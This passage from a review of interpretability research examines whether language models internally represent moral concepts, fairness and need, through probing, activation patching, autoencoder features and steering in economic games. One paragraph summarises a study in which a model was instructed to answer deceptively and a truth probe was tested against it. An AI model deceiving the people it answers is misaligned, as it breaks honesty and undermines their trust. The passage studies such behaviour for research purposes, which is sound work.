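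The measured similarity between concepts also depends heavily on the neutral texts. When six non-moral concepts were all contrasted with the same 40 neutral statements, their average cosine similarity rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral concepts. Contrasting anything distinctive with the same bland sentences is enough to create a shared component. This did not affect the moral probes, because each moral sentence had its own neutral partner.

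The shared component may still not be specifically moral. Care, fairness and loyalty are all kinds of moral concern, whereas tense and grammaticality have little to do with each other. Any group of related concepts, such as six kinds of weather, might share a component. Moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, so the component may reflect emotion. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a control using emotionally loaded but non-moral concepts is still missing.

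The directions also depend on the texts used to find them. A second fairness direction, derived from a published set of moral scenarios, had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with the first. That is well above what two random directions in such a large space would give, but the two directions are still far from identical. Some of the overlap may come from the component that all the foundations share.

### Why another method finds no separation

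In *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) compared the hidden states of 23 models with about 251,000 moral judgements from a collection of everyday social norms. They conclude that the models fail to represent the distinction between opposed moral categories, or how typical a case is of its category. Model size, architecture and post-training made no difference.

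Such a result could occur even with accurate probes. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for the topic and one for the verdict.

| Text | Topic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fair division of blankets | 10 | 1 |
| Unfair division of blankets | 10 | −1 |
| Fair division of wages | −10 | 1 |
| Unfair division of wages | −10 | −1 |

The two texts about blankets are 2 units apart, while the two fair divisions are 20 units apart. A method that groups texts by overall similarity would therefore separate them by topic, blankets or wages, and find no category of fair divisions. A probe that gives the topic a weight of 0 and the verdict a weight of 1 classifies all four correctly.

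Reblitz-Richardson found this pattern within a single model. Probes identified the foundations almost perfectly, but when an algorithm grouped the hidden states without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. Agreement peaked at 0.032, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Li, Teng and Wang may well have measured overall similarity, since they studied how models categorise cases. If so, the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

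The studies also test different distinctions. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral from neutral sentences, and Yu and colleagues' directions separate one foundation from the others. Neither method has to distinguish a fair act from an unfair one, whereas Li, Teng and Wang examined opposed categories. A model could clearly represent that a case concerns fairness without representing whether it is fair or unfair.

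Still, models' hidden states must differ in some relevant way between acceptable and unacceptable acts, because models compute their ratings from those states and often rate acceptable acts higher. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, makes the milder claim that models "often failed" to distinguish opposed categories.

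That paper also compared two ways of training on the same 251,334 judgements. Ordinary training on responses taught the models to give the intended judgements but did little to change how they grouped moral cases internally. Training the hidden states to match human categories improved the judgements less, but made the models harder to manipulate with disguised harmful requests.

### Moral content or the word "morally"

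None of these results settles whether a component that looks moral responds to moral content or to moral words. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) study this question in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, asks for a judgement and contains the word "morally", so a component that affects the answer could be responding to any of the three.

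The researchers wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, with a better and a worse version that differ in one to three tokens. Five people rated 242 of the pairs without knowing the purpose of the study, and 227 met the criteria:

- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground.
- 107 pairs about other norms: prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and the quality of evidence. One example is greeting or avoiding the host at a party.
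- 40 descriptive pairs, in which nobody's conduct is at issue, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought.

Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is". The researchers tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They scored an answer by adding the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "right", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving words. A model's preference for the better of two versions is that version's score minus the other's.

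They then looked for the attention heads that produce this preference. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Using a method called activation patching, they ran a model on the worse version, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and recorded how far the answer moved. For each pair, they calculated a head's share by dividing its effect by the sum of all the heads' effects, ignoring signs.

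The choice of comparison sentences can easily skew the results. In an early comparison, 442 of the 512 attention heads in one Llama model had significantly larger effects on moral sentences than on descriptive sentences that ended in phrases like "is typically". The average difference almost vanished when the comparison sentences were about other norms and also ended in "is morally".

The researchers kept the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality in this early search, then tested them on the new pairs.

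| The ten heads, across 14 models | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share on moral pairs ÷ share on other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Share on other norms ÷ share on descriptive pairs | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Loss of preference without the heads, moral pairs | 23% | 18% |
| Loss of preference without the heads, other norms | 28% | 21% |

The heads contribute as much to judging bad manners or poor evidence as to judging cruelty. They don't depend on the cue word "morally", since their share without it was four to five times that of ten random heads. On 400 everyday scenarios from ETHICS, an existing test of moral judgement, removing the ten heads cut the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for random heads.

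The heads also respond when nobody has done anything right or wrong. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad just happens to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without the cue word, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. Losing a raffle is bad luck, but it isn't necessarily unjust. A household with no blankets is also badly off, so these heads could respond to its situation whether or not the division was unjust.

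The results are weaker for choices. When models chose between the two versions as option A or B, removing the ten heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by 24% in the typical model. But in only 6 of the 14 models did this reduce the preference more than removing any of the random sets of ten heads. Dividing blankets is closer to choosing an option than to completing a sentence with "wrong", so different heads may matter for allocations.

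### Features that follow the cue word

The sparse autoencoder features gave a different result from the heads. In an early test on one Llama model, the researchers took 91 features that distinguished moral from neutral sentences, then swapped the sentences' endings.

| Content | Last word | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | morally | 0.150 |
| Another norm | morally | 0.108 |
| Neutral | morally | 0.096 |
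| Moral | typically | 0.007 |
| Neutral | typically, or similar | 0.001 |

The features were far more active on a neutral sentence ending in "morally" than on a moral sentence ending in "typically". The same was true of the new pairs in all 14 autoencoders, which covered seven of the models. When followed by "is morally", descriptive phrases activated such features 70–99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the cue word, the features' activation on moral phrases fell to 1–33% of its former level.

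With "ethically" at the end of the sentence, typical activation was 79% of its level with "morally", compared with 50% for "socially" and 31% for "logically". When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence, activation was only 18%, about the same as with no cue. The features thus respond mainly to the word at the position where the researchers read the hidden state.

This is what the word-association account would predict, but it applies to these features and not to the models as a whole. The autoencoders missed most of what changes between the two versions of a pair. Liga and colleagues measured this with

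R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²,

where d is the real difference between the two hidden states and d̂ is the difference between the autoencoder's reconstructions. A perfect reconstruction gives 1. With the cue word, R² was below zero in 13 of the 14 autoencoders, which means that assuming no difference at all would have been more accurate. Features for moral content could exist in the models and be missing from the autoencoders.

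Smaller sets of features, which the researchers chose for distinguishing moral pairs from other norms, mostly responded to content. The researchers selected such features on half of the new pairs and removed them on the other half, without the cue word. The preference on moral pairs then fell by 5–10% in four of ten autoencoders. Preferences on other norms changed little.

An autoencoder feature labeled "fairness" therefore needs the same word-swap test. If it activates on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is fair" but not on a story about a stolen inheritance that never uses the word "fair", it detects the word rather than the concept.

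### The kind of norm at stake

Although the ten heads treat all norms alike, the models distinguish between them. Liga and colleagues gave the models five example sentences and then a phrase to complete, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is a matter of". They compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". Each model's most probable standard matched the human raters' choice in 81–92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

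The information is also present when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Without the cue word, a linear probe on the combined output of the ten heads identified the standard 83% of the time in the typical model. The researchers kept both versions of each pair on the same side of the split between training and test data, and none of 600 versions with shuffled labels got more than 29% right. But probes on ten random heads also reached 83%, so the information is spread widely through the model, and being able to read it from a head is weak evidence of what that head does.

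Topic and wording could still have helped these probes. To check, the researchers wrote 35 "twins" that share a scenario but differ in who bears the consequence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. Probes trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin about 90% of the time with no further training. This is much better evidence than accuracy on ordinary moral and neutral texts, because the twins share nearly all their words.

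To test whether the information affects the verdict, the researchers estimated which direction in the middle layers makes a model more likely to produce words such as "morality" than words for other standards. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, they removed this direction or replaced it with the direction for another standard. Without the cue word, the preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by 2–11% in seven of the eight models. Preferences on the other pairs fell less or not at all.

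The effect is small compared with that of a general direction from unacceptable to acceptable. Adding that direction raised the scores of moral, other normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models, by 40–240% of the usual difference between the two versions.

Removing the category "moral" from a model may have only a small effect even if the model understands morality well, because the harm itself may still be represented. Similarly, a person can condemn a theft because it harms the owner, without first classifying it as a moral matter rather than one of etiquette. For distributive justice, removing the information about who is in need or who did the work would be more revealing.

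The models in this study are small, and the post-trained versions received plain text rather than the chat format they were trained on. The results describe how these models complete short English phrases, and the strongest current models might be organised differently.

### What "fairness" covers in these studies

The fairness directions in these studies are not directions for distributive justice. Moral Foundations Theory pairs fairness with cheating, and the moral pairs of Liga and colleagues differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty. A student who copies an exam answer acts unfairly, but nobody is dividing anything. A fairness probe could identify such cases perfectly and still not detect whether someone divides blankets or wages fairly.

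The category may also leave out what matters most in some divisions. The household with a newborn and no heating has a claim based on need, which the theory might well count under care rather than fairness. An examiner who looked only at the fairness direction could then conclude that the model does not represent the household's claim, when the model represents it elsewhere.

Even the part of fairness that concerns shares combines two ideas that can conflict. Yu and colleagues note that recent versions of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality, but they use one direction for both. Suppose two workers have $30 to divide and one did twice as much work as the other. An equal split gives each worker $15, while a proportional split gives $20 to the one who did more and $10 to the other. A single direction that averages over both ideas can show that a text is about fairness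 without showing which split the model would consider just.

### Training on one wording and testing on another

These studies leave out a fairly simple experiment, which is to train a probe on allocation problems that contain fairness vocabulary, test it on problems with that vocabulary removed, and then do the reverse. The probe can predict which of two people has the stronger claim based on need, which the facts of the scenario settle. The labels should not be "fair" and "unfair", because people disagree about those.

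In the worded set, the fairness words would agree with the facts, as they usually do in ordinary text. For example, Ana's field is dry and she "deserves" water, while "greedy" Ben's field is wet. The stripped set would give only the facts, in mirrored versions so that counting words doesn't reveal the answer. Training on each set and testing on both would give four accuracies. The figures below are invented to show what different patterns would suggest.

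| Worded → worded | Worded → stripped | Stripped → stripped | Stripped → worded | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 93% | 91% | Need has much the same direction under both wordings |
| 96% | 52% | 54% | 51% | The probe can read only the fairness words |
| 97% | 55% | 90% | 86% | Both are readable, but the words dominate when present |
| 95% | 54% | 91% | 53% | The direction for need changes with the wording |

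The third row shows why the reverse test is necessary. When the word "greedy" predicts the label as well as the wet field does, the probe may learn to rely on whichever signal is stronger. If that is the word, the probe would fail on stripped scenarios even though the model represents need. A probe trained on stripped scenarios can't have learned to rely on fairness words, so its success on scenarios that contain them would reveal the representation that the first probe missed.

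The examiner can also make the words and the facts conflict by calling Ana "greedy" and Ben "deserving" when Ana's field is dry and Ben's is wet. If the probe picks Ben, it is responding to the vocabulary.

A probe might also read the model's coming answer rather than the reason for it. The hidden state may already contain "more water to Ana" by the end of the question. Reading it earlier, after the facts but before the question, would reduce this risk. Researchers can also test the probe on burdens. If Ana is recovering from surgery and the manager has night shifts to assign, her stronger claim means that she should get fewer. A probe for who has the stronger claim would still point to Ana, even though her colleague should get more shifts.

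As in the behavioural tests, some scenarios should remove the need but keep its vocabulary, and others should use goods absent from the training set. The examiner should use separate scenarios to choose the layer, because the best of several dozen layers will score well partly by chance. With 200 independent test scenarios, a probe no better than chance will usually score between 43% and 57%, so small differences between the four accuracies mean little.

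Researchers would then need to repeat the procedure for effort, luck and prior claims, since a model might represent one of these reasons and not the others. Even a probe that passed every check would show only that the hidden states contain the information in a consistent form.

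## Changing internal features and watching the allocation

Even if a probe can read from a hidden state which farmer needs water most, later layers may not use that information when the model divides the water, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. To test whether they do, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the allocation changes.

A probe's success or failure at reading information from hidden states doesn't establish whether the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the hidden states at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes could read little of the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states at those positions, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

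Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a language model. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and used a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They then ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features in both flipped 13–27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features in only the probe's top 100 flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

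### Patching, removal and steering

Activation patching, one of three common ways to intervene on a model's internal activity, copies part of that activity from one prompt's run into another's. Liga and colleagues used it on attention heads.

Removal takes information out. For a set S of sparse autoencoder features, the researcher subtracts what they contribute to the hidden state:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the features i in S,

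where fᵢ is a feature's activation and dᵢ its direction. With a single direction from a probe, the researcher deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this test, in which Elazar and colleagues removed such directions and measured how much worse the model performed.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv, as Yu and colleagues did with their moral directions. A negative α pushes the state the opposite way. Patching and steering can show that a change is enough to move an answer, but removing information tests more directly whether the answer depends on it.

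### A generous and a selfish Llama

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* applied patching and steering to the dictator game. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker and kept the rest of the $100 prompt the same. They averaged the model's most likely amounts, weighted by probability.

The model gave 49.1% in the generous version, 22.1% in the selfish version, and 46.4% in a version with neither adjective. Most of the contrast therefore comes from "selfish", since adding "generous" hardly changed what the model gave.

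The researchers then looked for features that differed between the two prompts. They subtracted one hidden state from the other at the last token and measured how far the difference extended along each feature's direction. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts, which changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, used adjectives such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", or reworded the task. They kept only features that stood out in all nine pairs and always differed with the same sign, and selected the top 2,048. These make up 0.024% of the features across the model's 32 layers and cluster in the middle layers.

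Patching all 2,048 features moved giving much closer to its level under the other prompt. Most of this effect came from a small group. The researchers had sorted some of the features into "quick" ones, more active on fast judgements such as the sentiment of a film review, and "several-step" ones, more active on problems such as school mathematics. Under the generous prompt, replacing the 328 "several-step" features with their values from the selfish run cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Replacing the 327 "quick" features cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing random features from the remainder cut it by 0.6.

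For steering, the researchers combined the differences in these 655 features into one direction per layer and added it under the prompt with no adjective. Positive steering moved gifts towards an even split and negative steering moved them towards zero. The same directions also worked in games that had played no part in finding them:

- In the trust game, the model sends part of $100 to another player, the amount triples, and the other player may send some back. The model sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1.
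- In the public goods game, four players can each pay some of their $20 into a pool, and every dollar paid in returns 50 cents to each of them. Positive steering raised the model's contribution and negative steering lowered it.
- In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept.

As a placebo test, the researchers steered the model while it answered three short puzzles, and its answers hardly changed. One puzzle asked what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball.

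### Generosity, numbers or words

These experiments show that the features affect the model's gifts, but it is less clear what the features represent. The researchers used the words "generous" and "selfish" to find them, so the features may partly reflect the vocabulary of character traits. The researchers then labeled each feature by comparing the ten tokens it makes most likely with a word list. They labeled a feature "fairness" if those tokens included at least one word such as "fair", "equal", "split", "middle" or "50", and "self-interested" if they included at least one such as "zero", "keep", "all" or "small".

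By this method, about a third of the strategy features concerned fairness and two thirds concerned self-interest. But one of the fairness features mainly promotes "split" and "50", and one of the self-interest features mainly promotes "zero" and "0". When the whole answer is a number, a feature that promotes "50" may only help produce that number rather than represent a reason for choosing it, and it would affect giving just as strongly either way.

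The transfer between games is evidence against the narrowest version of this explanation, because a push towards the token "50" can't raise contributions from a budget of $20. A push towards larger numbers could, since a larger number is the more generous answer in nearly all these games. The exception is the responder in the ultimatum game, where a larger number means demanding more for oneself. Positive steering raised that number too. A responder who cared mainly about the other player's income would have accepted less, so "altruism" is a doubtful name for this direction. A norm of equal division or a tendency to name larger numbers would explain the result better.

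The puzzles don't settle this, because each has one correct answer (1, 5 and 7), and a small push may not change the model's answer if it is sure. A better placebo would ask for any number from 0 to 100 when nobody gains or loses, such as how many of 100 tiles to paint blue. The researchers also had the model divide $100 between a safe and a risky investment, and between today and next year. But they chose those tasks because generosity may be related to people's attitudes to risk and delay, so a shift in those tasks would be hard to interpret.

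The study also includes dictator games that could separate some of these explanations. In one, every dollar the model gives up becomes $4 for the other player, and in the other it becomes 25 cents. The ideal gift depends on the aim:

| Aim | Gift if $1 becomes $4 | Gift if $1 becomes 25 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | $20 (80 each) | $80 (20 each) |
| Largest total | $100 | $0 |
| Half of the original sum | $50 | $50 |

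Positive steering raised gifts in both games. In the second game, each extra dollar given reduces the combined payoff by 75 cents, so the direction does not simply favour the largest total. Comparing where gifts level off in the two games under stronger steering would help show whether the direction favours equal payoffs or just giving away half the money.

A generous player gives more to a stranger whether or not the stranger needs it or has earned it, so even a direction that represented generosity perfectly would not represent justice. An examiner could test a direction by steering the model with it while the model divides water between Ana and Ben and has no stake of its own. A direction that only balances the model's gain against someone else's should not change that division. If steering moved water towards the drier field, the direction would have to represent something more.

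Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found an altruism direction in Qwen 2.5 7B by comparing altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas. Steering with it raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100, which is more than a player who wanted equal shares would give.

### Steering towards equal payoffs

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to distributive justice because it steered a model towards several views of how to divide money. Llama 3 8B chose between two ways of splitting money with a partner in 240 settings, five times each. The researchers then estimated how strongly its choices followed each of four preferences: aversion to unequal payoffs, self-interest, a preference for the largest total ("social welfare"), and a wish to end up ahead of the partner.

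The table shows the estimated strength of each preference when the researchers steered or prompted the model towards it. Their own method stores several directions for each preference and uses the one that best fits the input.

| | Aversion to inequality | Self-interest | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| One fixed direction at each chosen attention head | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
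| Several directions, chosen by input | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Prompt that names the preference | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Prompt that also states the decision rule | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Steering made a mostly self-interested model clearly averse to inequality, although the test prompts never mentioned that preference. Steering worked about as well as telling the model, "Imagine that you are an equality-minded person." For aversion to inequality, the more elaborate method worked no better than using a single fixed direction.

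The directions came from texts full of fairness vocabulary. To get examples of aversion to inequality, Wang and colleagues told the model to be someone who "seeks fair and equal outcomes" and had it respond to ten scenarios about pizza, pay rises and children's treats. The resulting direction changes choices between bare sums of money, which is some evidence that its effect isn't purely about words. But the contrasting texts came from a character who accepts inequality that results from merit or effort. The direction therefore runs from rewarding merit to equalising, and steering along it may make a model ignore who did the work. Steering a model in a version of the spectator experiment where one worker has earned more than the other would test this.

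Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, steered a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the responder in the ultimatum game. Without steering, the model began to accept offers at about 30 tokens out of 100. Steering along a probe's direction, with target thresholds between 30 and 60, moved this threshold, though very strong steering added little. They trained the probe on the model's own decisions, labelling acceptance "high altruism" and refusal "low altruism". But a purely selfish responder also accepts every offer, so the probe's direction may represent only acceptance rather than altruism.

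Steering towards "altruism" makes the model accept less in this study but demand more in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. So the name researchers give a direction does not reliably predict its effect.

Fan and colleagues also looked at which features were most active during the game. The top three concerned payoffs in social settings, the theory of cooperation and competition, and the language of offers and counteroffers. Another active feature responded to descriptions of research experiments. Steering experiments that use famous games therefore have the same problem as behavioural experiments, which is that the model may recognise the test.

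### When an intervention misleads

Steering a model along an internal direction can change its answers even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found a direction in three models that separates moral questions framed around a rule from those framed around consequences. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering along it shifted the model's judgements substantially, but removing it had almost no selective effect. Shi suggests that the model stores the same information in several places, and claims only that the direction is sufficient to shift judgements. Vocabulary may be involved here too, since a simple keyword detector identified the framing of newly worded questions 75% of the time, compared with 59% for a probe.

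The size of the steering change also matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested steering that makes a model put verbs into the past tense or translate English into Spanish. The effective steering directions were 77 and 26 times as long as the change that normally occurs in the hidden state at that layer. When the directions were shortened to the normal length, the effect almost vanished. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt could produce.

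*Social Priors* (2026) compared two versions of a model that had been trained differently. In a trust task, the "prosocial" version transferred $5.74 on average and the "antisocial" version $4.08. Pushing the hidden states by about as much as they naturally differ changed these amounts by a few cents. Only a push about 80 times as large reversed which version transferred more, and the paper concludes that such an extreme state can't reveal what caused the original difference.

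The altruism study holds up better on this point. Patching copies values that the model produced, and α = 1 adds the difference that the adjectives caused, although adding it at many layers at once may add up to a larger change. But the patching results concern the effect of an adjective, so they don't show that the same features produce the near-even split when the prompt contains no adjective.

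Patching along a single direction can also misidentify where a model stores the difference between two prompts, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts, so the model isn't using it to tell them apart. Patching B with A's value along the diagonal (1, 1) adds 1 to both numbers, which turns B's state from (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The change in the second number changes the answer, so the diagonal looks like the place where the model stores the difference, even though the patch has only carried a difference the model ignores into a number it wasn't using.

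Successful steering also does not identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used two methods to compute directions for traits such as politeness and positive sentiment. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were partly opposite (a cosine of −0.54), but the steered texts scored almost the same. Two directions that both had little effect would also produce similar scores, so this result is most worrying where steering clearly works.

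Steering one behaviour often changes others, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict these side effects. In Sun and Zhang's experiments, strong steering made answers less coherent and sometimes switched them from English to Chinese. Strong steering against altruism increased some offers. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, strong positive steering tripled the altruism ratings that another model gave the answers but raised payments by only half. Steering with a forgiveness direction made the model sound more forgiving but send less money. An examiner should therefore measure the allocation itself, because the accompanying text may change when the allocation does not.

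Only people with access to a model's weights can run these tests. Most of the models tested are open, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest has 70 billion. As with the probing studies, the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

### Removing need

No published study seems to have tested whether a model uses a representation of need to divide goods. An examiner could test this with the need–taste pair. She would write several hundred stripped, closely matched versions in which two people differ either in how much of a vitamin they absorb or in how much they enjoy the food. She would use half of them to find the direction from the average hidden state in the taste scenarios to the average in the need scenarios. In the other half, she would set every hidden state's position along that direction to the overall average, so that the direction no longer separates need from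 taste.

The main measure is again D, the difference between the need and taste cases in how often the answers equalise benefits. If the model uses the direction, D should fall to about zero. The examiner would also check that the model can still add up the benefits of a given division and say whether the people want the food for the vitamin or the taste. The numbers below are invented.

| | D | Arithmetic correct | Purpose of the food correct | Likely explanation |
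|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 42 | 95% | 97% | |
| After removal, model 1 | 3 | 94% | 96% | The direction gives need its weight in the division |
| Model 2 | 4 | 58% | 95% | The model can no longer calculate equal benefits |
| Model 3 | 2 | 94% | 53% | The model has lost the fact itself |
| Model 4 | 40 | 95% | 96% | The model doesn't use the direction, or has other copies |

Model 1 would provide the best evidence for the concept account. Model 3 is harder to interpret, because anyone who forgets why people want the food will treat the two cases alike, even if they understand justice well. For model 4, the examiner should look for the information again with a new probe, remove the direction it finds, and repeat until no probe can find the information.

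D can also reach zero for an uninteresting reason, such as the model giving the same answer to everything. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, so it mostly pushed the model towards "false". The examiner should therefore report both percentages behind D and compare the result with those from removing random directions and directions for unrelated properties. She should also remove a direction for fairness vocabulary. If this reduced D to zero in scenarios with fairness terms and removing the need direction did not, that would support the word-association account.

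Varying the question after an internal edit would also help show whether the edit changed the model's reason for an allocation or only its answer. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a changing state, edited the state internally, and then varied the next instruction. In 80–91% of cases, the model applied the new instruction to the edited state, so the edit had changed what it was computing from. To test need, the examiner could edit the hidden state to make Ben, rather than Ana, the one recovering from surgery, and then ask the model to divide different things. If the edit changes who is in need, Ben should get more of the neighbours' meals and fewer of the night shifts, but if it only makes the model give Ben more of whatever is being divided, he will get more of both.
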